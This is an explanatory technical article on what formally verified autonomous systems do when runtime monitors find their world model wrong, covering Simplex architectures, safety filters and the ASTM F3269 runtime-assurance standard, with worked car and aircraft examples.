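# What a safety-verified system should do when its model of the world is found to be wrong

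## What an alarm says and what it leaves unknown

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property, for instance that a car never hits an obstacle. Engineers apply it to autonomous systems because a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tested. A proof about a car relies on a world model, a description of how the car moves, how accurate its sensors are and what the traffic around it may do. This model can turn out to be wrong while the car is on the road, so some systems carry a monitor, a program that compares sensor readings with what the model allows. The monitor raises an invalidation alarm when observations become impossible or too unlikely under the model. The system's fallback is whatever it then does in place of normal operation.

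### A guarantee with a condition

A verified guarantee has the form "if the world behaves as model M allows, property P holds". The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes safety guarantees for advanced AI, includes this condition in its definition: the system satisfies its specification "with respect to the world model".

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). According to its world model, M, the brakes can always slow it by at least 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs at most 400/12, or about 33 metres, to stop. The controller starts full braking 40 metres from the obstacle, so if M is true, the car provably stops in time. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 5.5 m/s², M is false, but the car still stops after about 36 metres,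 before reaching the obstacle. At 4 m/s² it would need 50 metres, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof covers neither case. When M is false, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe P, but this does not show that P is false.

Mitsch and Platzer write in *ModelPlex*, which presents a method for deriving monitors from safety proofs, that "all bets are off" when the real system does not fit the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) restates this in logic. There, [car]¬collision means that every run of the modelled car avoids a collision, and ⟨a⟩collision means that at least one run of some behaviour a leads to one. As long as the observed behaviour is compatible with the model, the proof applies to the real car. After a mismatch, [a]¬collision no longer follows, so ⟨a⟩collision may be true, but the mismatch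 does not prove it.

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) that developers cannot confirm assumptions about an environment until they know which environment it will be, so part of the verification has to continue after deployment. Even a small chance of error at each step also adds up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. The real probability may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm, but the bound does not account for that.

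*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the proposal, offers runtime monitoring with a conservative fallback as a further layer of defence. A commenter replies that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if one believed there was a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but monitoring is useful with a conditional guarantee because it checks the condition that the proof assumes. The objection still has some force, since once the condition fails, safety depends on the monitor and the fallback, and the original proof may cover neither.

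### How an alarm arises

The simplest monitor subtracts the predicted value from the measured one and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, leaves a fixed band. The band has to be wider than ordinary sensor noise, so a small error can stay inside it indefinitely. A sequential test can accumulate weak evidence over many steps. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the model at every step, on terms that yield no profit on average under any behaviour the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the model is right, the chance of an alarm over a run of any length is at most α. If the model is wrong and the logarithm of the wealth grows by g per step on average, the alarm takes about log(1/α)/g steps.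 A stricter limit on false alarms or a subtler error therefore lengthens the delay, and the system acts on the false model until the alarm. The alarm is immediate only when the monitor observes an outcome that the model rules out altogether.

In their worked example, an agent walks along a line of cells. The model puts the probability that a step to the right succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85, but a wind raises the true probability to 0.95. One permissible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Even at the model's highest probability, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, just below break-even. If the agent always heads right in the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step, and with α at 0.05 the alarm comes after about 67 steps. A car that takes ten readings a second at 20 m/s travels 134 metres in 67 readings.

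That calculation also overstates how well the monitor performs, because it starts with a bet that already suits the wind. In a version with thirteen cells and an agent that mostly heads left, a reference monitor that knew the true dynamics in advance needed about 130 steps on average to detect the wind. Monitors that had to learn their bets needed between 350 and 2,100, depending on the design. One design uses only the probability of each outcome under the model. When the agent goes left and right equally often, the errors cancel in that measure and the monitor cannot detect the wind at all. The absence of an alarm is therefore rather weak evidence that the model is right.

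### What the alarm leaves open

Suppose the alarm goes off because the car brakes fully but slows by only 4 m/s², when the model predicted at least 6. The road may be wet, the brake pads worn or the load too heavy. Or the brakes may be fine, and the road slopes downhill or the accelerometer has drifted. The alarm alone doesn't show which part of M has failed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the field, identifies six stages where errors can enter: observations, stored state, predicted dynamics, the evaluation of plans, the execution of actions, and the feedback that updates the model. An error at an early stage can spread to later ones, so the mismatch may appear at a later stage than the error that caused it.

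Engineers can narrow this down by giving separate assumptions separate monitors. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) takes this approach, arguing that a single monitor for the complete set of assumptions is hard to build, while monitors for parts of it are feasible. Locating the error more precisely seems to make detection slower. In the example of the windy line, the slowest monitor learned about every transition separately, and its records would best show where the model had gone wrong. The faster monitors pool evidence from many places, which makes the error harder to locate.

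An alarm also leaves the size of the error unknown. A large error seen briefly and a slight one seen for a long time can push the gambler's wealth over the same threshold. The speed of the alarm is a poor gauge too, since the same wind took 350 steps to detect with one design and 2,100 with another. Some monitors do estimate size. Kurečka and colleagues cite earlier work by Henzinger and colleagues that tracks an interval for the average discrepancy between prediction and outcome. But that average covers only the kind of discrepancy that its scoring rule measures. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that well-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable or a wrong structure. For example, if a model has no term for water on the road, better estimates of its other terms will not add one.

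The state estimate, the system's running judgement of its position and speed, may also be wrong. The car needs to know its speed and its distance from the obstacle to respond at all. Cars commonly infer speed from how fast the wheels turn, and a wheel that slides under braking turns too slowly, so the wet road that falsified the braking assumption may have corrupted the speed reading too. The monitor also depends on such estimates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) ties the validity of any runtime monitor to whether the representations through which it observes physical states are correct. An alarm may therefore mean that the physics has changed or that the state estimate is wrong, and the two call for different responses.

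Passengers would most like to know whether the car is in danger now, but they can't learn much about that from the alarm either. The alarm is associated with danger only if the designers chose assumptions whose failure is associated with danger. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* calls such assumptions safety-relevant, and treats safety-relevance as a separate property that has to be shown. If the model is safety-relevant up to an error e₁, and a sufficient assumption is safety-relevant up to e₂, then the chance of remaining safe once the assumption has failed is at most e₁ + e₂. With both errors at 0.05, that chance would be at most one in ten, and an alarm would be a strong sign of danger. The braking assumption is very different, because most cars on wet roads hit nothing and the extra seven metres in the controller's rule keep the car safe through many failures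 of M. A larger margin makes the alarm a poorer sign of danger, because the car is more likely to stay safe when the assumption fails.

### Two triggers for a fallback

Systems fall back for two different reasons, which are often confused. A boundary trigger fires when the state comes close to the edge of a region that is safe according to the model. This is often the recoverable region, from which a backup controller can still keep the system safe. In the car, the trigger fires when the gap has shrunk to 40 metres and stopping takes 33. The designers foresaw the approach to the edge, and P is true because the car brakes at that point, so the trigger is not a sign that the model is wrong.

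An invalidation alarm means that the edge of the safe region may be in the wrong place. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the edge is at 50 metres, so a car with a gap of 45 metres has already left the region, even though it is well inside according to the model. A car with only the boundary trigger would start braking at 40 metres, as designed, and crash because it needs 50 metres to stop.

Mitsch and Platzer similarly distinguish control violations from model violations. If the controller issues a command outside the verified rules, the monitor can catch it before it reaches the brakes or the steering, and the fallback sends a safe command instead. Their theorem then guarantees that the system remains within the conditions of the safety proof. The monitor can detect a model violation only from its physical effects, after they have happened. In software it may be enough to suspend the program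 and raise an error, but for a physical system, they remark, "there is no way of reverting time". Their theorem for this case is therefore weaker. It covers only a fallback that steps in at the start of the violation, and only motion that follows the modelled equations from then on, even though those equations have just failed if, for example, the road is wet.

For this reason, *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* calls for runtime checks on whether the model still applies and whether the backup is still feasible. If both checks rely on the same model, a finding that the backup is feasible is worth little unless the model is also found to apply.

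### Responses, and whether there is a safe state to reach

After an alarm, the system can switch to a simpler controller, usually one with its own proof. It can also stop, hand control to a person, or degrade in steps, giving up speed, workspace or particular functions while keeping the rest. Or it can continue cautiously, choosing only actions that are safe under all of several candidate models that still fit the data. None of these responses requires a diagnosis, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, warns that high-risk operation should not continue unchanged merely because the fault remains unclassified.

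Designers can also combine the responses. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI agents in settings such as supply chains and hospitals, proposes escalating responses: a breach of a hard threshold narrows the permitted actions, a persistent breach brings back a conservative policy, and a sustained state of high risk requires a person's authorisation before the system commits to anything. This suits an alarm that conveys so little, because the response grows with the evidence. But escalation takes time. Supply chains change over hours to weeks, so a manager can read a report before deciding, whereas a car 45 metres from an obstacle has about two seconds to respond.

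The right response depends largely on whether the system has a safe state within reach. A fail-safe system responds to a failure by moving to a state in which it does no harm, even though it no longer does its job. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance, because stopping would itself be dangerous. A parked robot can be fail-safe simply by cutting the power to its motors and staying where it is. An aircraft in flight can't safely shut down until a pilot or an automatic system has flown the descent and landed it.

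Many machines fall between the parked robot and the aircraft, and the same machine may be safe to stop at one moment but not at another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that an immediate stop may suit a stationary robot arm but endanger a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. A car is safe when standing still away from traffic, but it has to drive there. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling an AI system when its world model looks inaccurate, but note that nobody could safely disable the controller of a self-driving car in use. They therefore ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their example of an automated car, the backup has a smaller specification to meet and its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. If a backup assumed only 3 m/s² of braking, its proof would still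 be valid on the wet road, provided it took over with at least 67 metres left to stop.

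## Switching to a simpler verified controller

An invalidation alarm can come at any moment, so a backup controller must always be able to take over. The Simplex architecture keeps this possible throughout normal operation. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can verify, runs the system, while a simpler baseline controller with its own safety proof stands by. At regular intervals, a decision module checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after one more interval under the advanced controller. If it might not, the module immediately switches to the baseline controller. This boundary trigger works without an alarm, but an alarm can also activate the same switch.

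### From software upgrades to a general principle

Simplex began as a way to change the software of machines without stopping them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition system, which coats semiconductor wafers with thin films. With Simplex, engineers can try new control software on the running plant even though it may contain faults that testing missed, because a trusted controller takes over if the new software malfunctions.

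*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) turns this into a general principle. It questions the widespread belief that diversity makes software more robust and proposes a form of forward recovery, in which a system responds to an error by moving on to a good state.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but can't verify a faster, more complicated program. They can still use the fast program safely. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, and the fast program affects only how soon it arrives.

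Control commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Sha's solution is to execute a doubtful command if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state, and to reject it otherwise. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise. The 747 laws had been in use for over 25 years, so confidence in this backup came largely from experience.

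### One decision cycle

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, defines three kinds of state that the decision module has to distinguish. A state is safe if it is not one of the unsafe states, such as a collision. It is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over from that state and keep the system safe forever. The definition has no time limit because nobody knows in general how long the baseline controller will need to overcome the system's momentum. A recoverable state is also a switching state if the advanced controller could take the system to an unrecoverable state before the decision module's next check.

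The car from the previous section approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its baseline controller brakes at 6 m/s². Ten metres from the obstacle, the car is still safe because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because it needs 33.3 metres to stop. To find the switching states, the designer also has to know how often the module checks and what the advanced controller could do between checks. In this example, the module checks every 0.1 s and the advanced controller can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s².

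1. The module reads the state: a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of d metres.
2. It predicts the worst that the advanced controller could do before the next check. At full acceleration the car would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres and reach 20.3 m/s.
3. It tests whether the car would remain safe during the interval and be recoverable at the end of it. From 20.3 m/s the baseline controller needs 20.3²/12 = 34.34 metres to stop, so the test is whether d − 2.015 is at least 34.34.
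4. If the test passes, the advanced controller keeps control for another 0.1 s. If it fails, the baseline controller takes over.

The car must therefore switch at about 36.4 metres. At 20 m/s, the switching states are those with a gap between 33.3 and 36.4 metres. The previous section's rule of braking at 40 metres was slightly more cautious than necessary.

Because the module checks only at intervals, the switch rarely happens at exactly 36.4 metres. Suppose the gap is 38 metres at one check. In the worst case, the car accelerates fully until the next check and is then 35.98 metres away at 20.3 m/s. It could still stop in that distance, so the advanced controller continues. If the car does accelerate fully, a further interval of full acceleration after the next check would leave 33.9 metres, but stopping would take 35.4. The baseline controller therefore takes over at that check and stops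 the car 1.6 metres from the obstacle.

The threshold depends heavily on the interval between checks. With a check every 0.5 s, the car would have to switch at about 48.9 metres. The threshold also depends on how much information the module has about the advanced controller. Yang and colleagues assume the module can read the current command and that the command stays constant until the next check. If the module could detect that the advanced controller was holding the car's speed constant, it could wait until 35.3 metres.

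### The safety argument and its assumptions

The proof is by induction over the checks. The system starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at some later check. If the test passes, the system stays safe until the next check and is recoverable again at that check. If the test fails, the baseline controller takes over while the state is still recoverable and keeps the system safe from then on. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller may be a neural network or even a person. Sha's example is a patient who presses a button for more painkiller after surgery. The infusion pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

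The argument is short, but it uses quite a few assumptions:

- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- The module reads the true state at every check. If the car's sensors overstate the gap by up to a metre, the designer has to add a metre to the threshold.
- The prediction includes everything that could happen before the next check, including disturbances. If the car can really accelerate at 4 m/s², the 36.4 metres are wrong.
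- The proof of the baseline controller is correct, and the physical system responds as the proof assumes. Here, the brakes must deliver 6 m/s² as soon as the controller commands it.
- The module decides in time. Yang and colleagues require it to finish the prediction within one interval, but their induction treats the switch as instantaneous. If the module took 0.05 s to decide, the car would travel another metre first, and the threshold would have to allow for that.
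- Faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the decision module or the baseline controller, and can't delay them. Sha lists protection and timeliness among the properties that engineers have to verify.
- The hardware works. Simplex is meant to tolerate faults in the advanced controller's software, and Yang and colleagues exclude hardware failures explicitly.

Several of these assumptions are part of the world model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

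### Computing the recoverable region

For the car, the stopping-distance formula gives the region directly, as the states where the gap is at least v²/12. Most systems have no such formula, so designers have to compute a region that they can prove to be recoverable. The region can leave out some recoverable states, which only causes needless switches, but the induction fails if it includes even one unrecoverable state.

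The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that falls while the baseline controller is running. A system that starts below a certain level therefore stays below it. If the dynamics and the baseline controller are both linear, the state x follows ẋ = Ax for some matrix A. The designer looks for a function V(x) = xᵀPx that is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases over time. This requires a positive definite matrix P for which AᵀP + PA is negative definite. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and if the designer scales it to fit inside the safety limits, every state in it is recoverable. The method takes little computation, but nonlinear systems have to be linearised first, and the ellipsoid may leave out many recoverable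 states.

Reachability analysis applies to many more systems. It computes all the states a system could reach from a given starting set, and it can handle nonlinear hybrid systems, which change abruptly between modes, such as a pump that is on or off. The designer uses it offline to show that the baseline controller never reaches an unsafe state. Yang and colleagues describe its drawbacks. The number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. The computed sets are deliberately too large, to make sure they include every reachable state, and the excess grows with time. To prove that the system stays safe forever, the analysis must find a fixpoint, a set that the system never leaves, and the growing excess can prevent that. Analysts also need experience and much experimentation to tune the software.

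Reachability analysis is much easier in real time, because the module only has to predict one interval ahead from a known state. Yang and colleagues cite an online algorithm considered for systems with up to 30 variables. If the calculation is too slow, designers can divide the states and commands into cells and store each cell's reachable set in a table, though this makes the module more cautious. They can also combine methods, as in a design by Johnson and colleagues that Yang and colleagues describe. The module uses a Lyapunov ellipsoid for most decisions. Near the ellipsoid's edge, it calculates whether the baseline controller could bring the system back inside within a limited time, and if so, the advanced controller keeps control.

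A barrier certificate is a function B that proves safety without computing where the system goes. B must be positive in every unsafe state and at most zero in every initial state. It must never increase while the baseline controller is running, and a change of mode must not raise it above zero. A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. For the car, B = v²/12 − d works. It is positive in any collision at speed, since d is then zero. Under braking at 6 m/s², v²/12 falls exactly as fast as the gap closes, so B stays constant. Under harder braking, B falls. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, B is −6.7, so the car is recoverable.

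Yang and colleagues used optimisation software to search for such functions. In their first case study, the level of a water tank has to stay above 0 and below 11. The software took 1.1 seconds to find a region from about 0.04 to 10.97, nearly the whole permitted range. For a car that has to stop at a sign, it took 1.5 seconds, but it found a certificate only after the researchers moved the sign 1.3 units closer in the model. Rounding errors can make the software return wrong answers, so they checked both certificates with a separate logical solver, which took under 0.3 seconds each time.

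These examples have only one and two continuous variables, though Yang and colleagues cite an industrial application of the same technique with ten. The method suits nonlinear systems whose dynamics and mode changes are polynomials, though they still had to alter their models slightly to satisfy the software. They use each method where it requires the least computation: barrier certificates to verify the baseline controller over unlimited time, and reachability analysis to cover the short interval between checks.

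### Black-Box Simplex: checking a plan instead of a controller

All these methods need a baseline controller that is simple enough to analyse, which excludes many controllers that work well in practice. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In this design the baseline controller can be wrong, because the decision module relies on a stored sequence of commands that it has already checked.

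At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller produces a plan that starts with this command and continues with the baseline controller's own commands, which should bring the system to safety. The module simulates the plan, or computes reachable sets if there is uncertainty. It accepts the plan only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits both during the plan and while repeating the last command forever afterwards. An accepted plan replaces the stored one, and the system executes the advanced controller's command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan. The advanced controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes.

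At 36.4 metres, the car could plan to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 s, brake at 6 m/s² until it stands still, and then hold the brakes. This takes 36.36 metres, so the plan passes. After the car executes the first command, a new plan that starts with more acceleration fails, so the car brakes as the stored plan specifies. The threshold is the same as before, but nobody had to derive a recoverable region. The designer does need to know a way to end the plan that is permanently safe. For example, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing place, and a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't intersect until a person intervenes.

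Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem, also proved by induction, states that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided the first stored plan is permanently safe and the module accepts only permanently safe plans. A module that rejected every plan would meet the requirement on the module, but the system would never execute the advanced controller's commands. The second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the system always executes them. Each command must leave a safe continuation available, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

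Their first case study is a simulation of robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a test with seven robots, which have 28 state variables between them, computing the reachable sets with uncertainty included took about 2 milliseconds, fast enough for a decision module.

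Safety now depends on the module's test, and such a test is easy to get wrong. For the robots, no pair may come within 1.7 units during the plan, and at the end of the plan the straight lines ahead of the robots must not cross. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that no pair will collide afterwards, because the robots keep their velocities from then on. But suppose that when the plan ends, one robot is moving slowly east and another is approaching from the north, heading south along a line one unit to the west of the first. The lines ahead of them don't cross, yet the second robot will pass within about one unit of the first. The test as described would accept such a plan, although this problem didn't occur in the simulations.

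The second case study uses a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft. The baseline controller consists of neural networks that compress the rules of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The advanced controller flies every aircraft straight across a circle, which would make them all collide in the middle. Mehmood and colleagues compared the networks on their own with Black-Box Simplex, which they set to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

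| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks let them get much closer than 500 feet, the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but forced them into much larger detours than Black-Box Simplex did. With fifteen, Black-Box Simplex stayed within its limit by half a foot. Such a narrow margin is acceptable only because the module predicted the flights with the same model that the simulation used. A real aircraft would deviate from the prediction, so the module would need a larger margin or reachable sets that allow for the deviation.

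The simulation may also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. One processor simulating all fifteen aircraft in turn could look ahead only about seven seconds between commands. An aircraft needs nearly a minute to reach the centre of the circle, so checking a complete plan would probably require several processors or faster code.

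A stored plan also has a disadvantage after an invalidation alarm, because it is a fixed list of commands and doesn't correct for drift. In the robot study, a small uncertainty about velocity therefore made the predicted positions spread further with every step. An ordinary baseline controller reads its sensors as it runs and can correct some of the error. After the alarm, the car would be following a plan that the module had checked only against the model now in doubt.

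### Proofs on demand

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) keeps the verified baseline controller but lets its recoverable region grow. The system starts with a small proven region. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the system outside this region, the software tries to prove that the baseline controller would also be safe from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the region, along with every state the baseline controller would pass through from there. The proof must show that these states lead back into the old region or form a new set that the system never leaves, so that the induction behind the safety guarantee remains valid.

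In their example, a variable x has to stay between −3 and 8, while the advanced controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller tries to go to 4, the software proves that the baseline controller can bring x back down, and the region grows to 4. At 6 the proof fails, because the baseline controller would let x keep rising past the limit. The software then repairs the baseline controller with a patch, a short sequence of commands that returns the system to the region, in this case "down" twice. A second repair extends the region to 8.

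A larger test used a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car has to stay on the track and leave the kerbs, the outer tenth on each side, within two time units. The baseline controller steers to the centre line and stops. The first lap required many proofs, and later laps about 40 each. Each proof covers a box around the new state. In a run of 7.5 laps without an initial region, the smallest boxes required 2,945 extensions, and the baseline controller stepped in 123 times. Boxes four times as wide required only 803 extensions, but more of the attempted proofs failed, and the baseline controller stepped in 268 times.

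On a desktop computer, the ordinary switching test took about 10 milliseconds and a proof took less than a second. A car that checks every 0.1 s can't wait for a proof, so Maderbacher and colleagues allow the baseline controller to take over while the proof runs separately. The result is then ready the next time the car reaches a similar state. Repairs are far slower. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, and Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before deployment.

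The simulated car could change its speed instantly, so its baseline controller could stop it with no braking distance. Proofs for a car with momentum would involve more variables and would probably take longer. An unnecessarily small region also keeps the car well away from the true limit, which gives it some protection if the model is slightly wrong. Each successful proof enlarges the region and so removes part of that protection.

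### Safety filters: adjusting the command

A Simplex switch can be abrupt. At 36 metres, the car may go from full acceleration to full braking, even though slightly weaker acceleration would still have left it recoverable. A safety filter instead chooses the command u that is closest to the advanced controller's command u₀, minimising ‖u − u₀‖², among those that keep the next state recoverable. If u₀ already does so, the filter does not change it.

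At 36 metres and 20 m/s, this filter would reduce an acceleration of 3 m/s² to about 1.96. The car would then be on the edge of the recoverable region, and the filter would permit only full braking at the next check, having delayed it by only a tenth of a second. Designers therefore often limit how fast the system may approach the edge, which is the idea behind control barrier functions.

Suppose the spare distance, d − v²/12, can shrink by at most a tenth at each check. At 20 m/s the filter then starts to reduce full acceleration at about 64 metres. Below 53 metres the car has to slow down, and at 50 metres it has to brake at about 1 m/s². The passengers get a smoother ride, but the filter intervenes nearly 30 metres before Simplex would.

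For systems with a finite number of states, such as a robot on a grid, engineers use similar devices called shields. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that software can construct shields automatically from a model and a specification, using techniques from model checking and game theory.

Mehmood and colleagues object that a filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and that the problem may have no solution or the solver may fail to find a good one. For the car, full braking is a solution whenever the car is inside the recoverable region and the model is right. But if a noisy reading puts the car at 33 metres and 20 m/s, no available command meets the condition, and the filter needs a separate rule for what to do. Black-Box Simplex would continue with its stored plan.

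An invalidation alarm creates a similar difficulty, because the filter's condition comes from a model that may now be wrong. The filter has no second controller to switch to, so its designer has to supply one or prepare a stricter condition based on weaker assumptions.

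## Runtime assurance in aviation: ASTM F3269 and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Before an authority certifies flight software, the developer normally has to show that the program does what its written requirements specify and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains that a neural network can't pass this test because nobody can trace its code back to requirements, so the usual methods can't rule out unintended behaviour. Runtime assurance lets developers fly such a function unverified. Trusted monitors serve as the Simplex decision module, and a recovery function serves as the baseline controller.

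### The standard and its two editions

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, set out this approach in standard F3269 in 2017. The current version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the unverified part the complex function. This can be any algorithm, component or system that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance. Examples include a neural network and a car part with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. Developers can improve the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, because the safety case depends mainly on the parts around it.

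A redline, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), shows ASTM's changes to the 2017 wording. The 2017 edition focused on unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 edition may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. Under the 2021 edition, a person may act as either the complex function or the recovery function. That edition was still active in June 2026.

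### Following the data

The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269 specifies four trusted components. Suppose a neural network flies a small delivery aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres above the ground.

1. The input manager receives the sensor data. It drops invalid values or marks them as out of range, then checks dynamic consistency by comparing independent measurements through a known model of behaviour. If the barometer shows a rapid descent and the satellite receiver shows level flight, at least one of them is wrong. The input manager also has to report the accuracy, precision, latency and update rate of the data it passes on.
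2. The safety monitor evaluates the network's commands, the behaviour of the aircraft or both. It must detect behaviour which indicates that the aircraft will leave its safe state, and it must select exactly one source of commands at any time. If several monitors make conflicting recommendations, an arbitrator chooses between them.
3. The switch accepts this selection only from the safety monitor and passes on commands from the selected source. The designer has to ensure that the change from one source to another causes no harmful jolt.
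4. The recovery function must have its output ready when the monitor selects it. It may use only trusted data, and it must keep the aircraft within predefined bounds, here at least 30 metres above the ground. If several recovery functions are available, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome.

The monitor triggers recovery at a threshold above the 30-metre bound. The network flies the aircraft above this threshold, in the nominal region, and the recovery function takes over between the threshold and the bound. The recovery function may return the aircraft to the nominal region, where the network can resume control, or keep it safely below the threshold. The 2017 edition also distinguished temporary recovery from terminal recovery, which lasts until the flight ends. ASTM counts a descent below 30 metres as a failure of the runtime assurance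 system, even if the network caused the descent.

The protected system can be just part of an aircraft. *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the standard's second edition by Nagarajan, Kannan and others who worked on it, explains that a designer could apply the same architecture to an engine or to software that combines sensor readings.

### Why the trusted parts need the higher assurance level

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted components must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job requires. Aviation engineers grade functions by the consequences of failure, and level A applies where failure could be catastrophic. If a wrong autopilot command could crash the aircraft, the autopilot's job is at level A. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must then meet level A, but the network that normally does the job does not have to.

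The reason is that nobody has enough evidence that the network will never command a dive, so engineers have to assume that it might. If it does and the monitor misses it, the consequences are the same as if there were no monitor. In the 2021 edition, ASTM states the rule less directly. It requires the level given in the larger system's specification and recommends deriving that level from the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause.

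The arrangement therefore saves work only if the trusted parts are easier to verify than the network. Cofer asks whether engineers can define such monitors and backups. A backup can be simpler than the network, like the baseline controller in Simplex, but a monitor is harder to simplify. To tell whether a network has misread a camera image, a monitor might have to interpret the image almost as well as the network does.

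Cofer's team avoided this problem for an aircraft taxiing on its own. The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images and guides the steering. The monitors only have to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. One integrates GPS velocity, another finds the line with conventional image processing, and a third integrates acceleration in case the other two are unavailable. Software that has been proved correct selects the estimate with the highest confidence and commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

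To provoke errors, the team trained networks badly, for example only on morning images, and then ran them at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rate, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

### Coverage

A recovery function is useful only where it works, and only if a monitor can tell when to activate it. The 2021 edition therefore requires designers to compute the coverage of the system. For each recovery function i, they determine the set D_RFi of operating points at which they can assure before flight that it would keep the aircraft safe or restore the lost function. For each monitor j, they determine the set D_Mj of points at which it can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is then

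D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

At each permitted point, at least one recovery function and at least one monitor must work. Suppose a survey drone is permitted to fly between 5 and 120 metres. Its parachute works from 40 metres upwards, and its camera-guided automatic landing works up to 30 metres. Its only monitor uses a laser altimeter with a range of 100 metres. The drone is therefore covered from 5 to 30 metres and from 40 to 100 metres.

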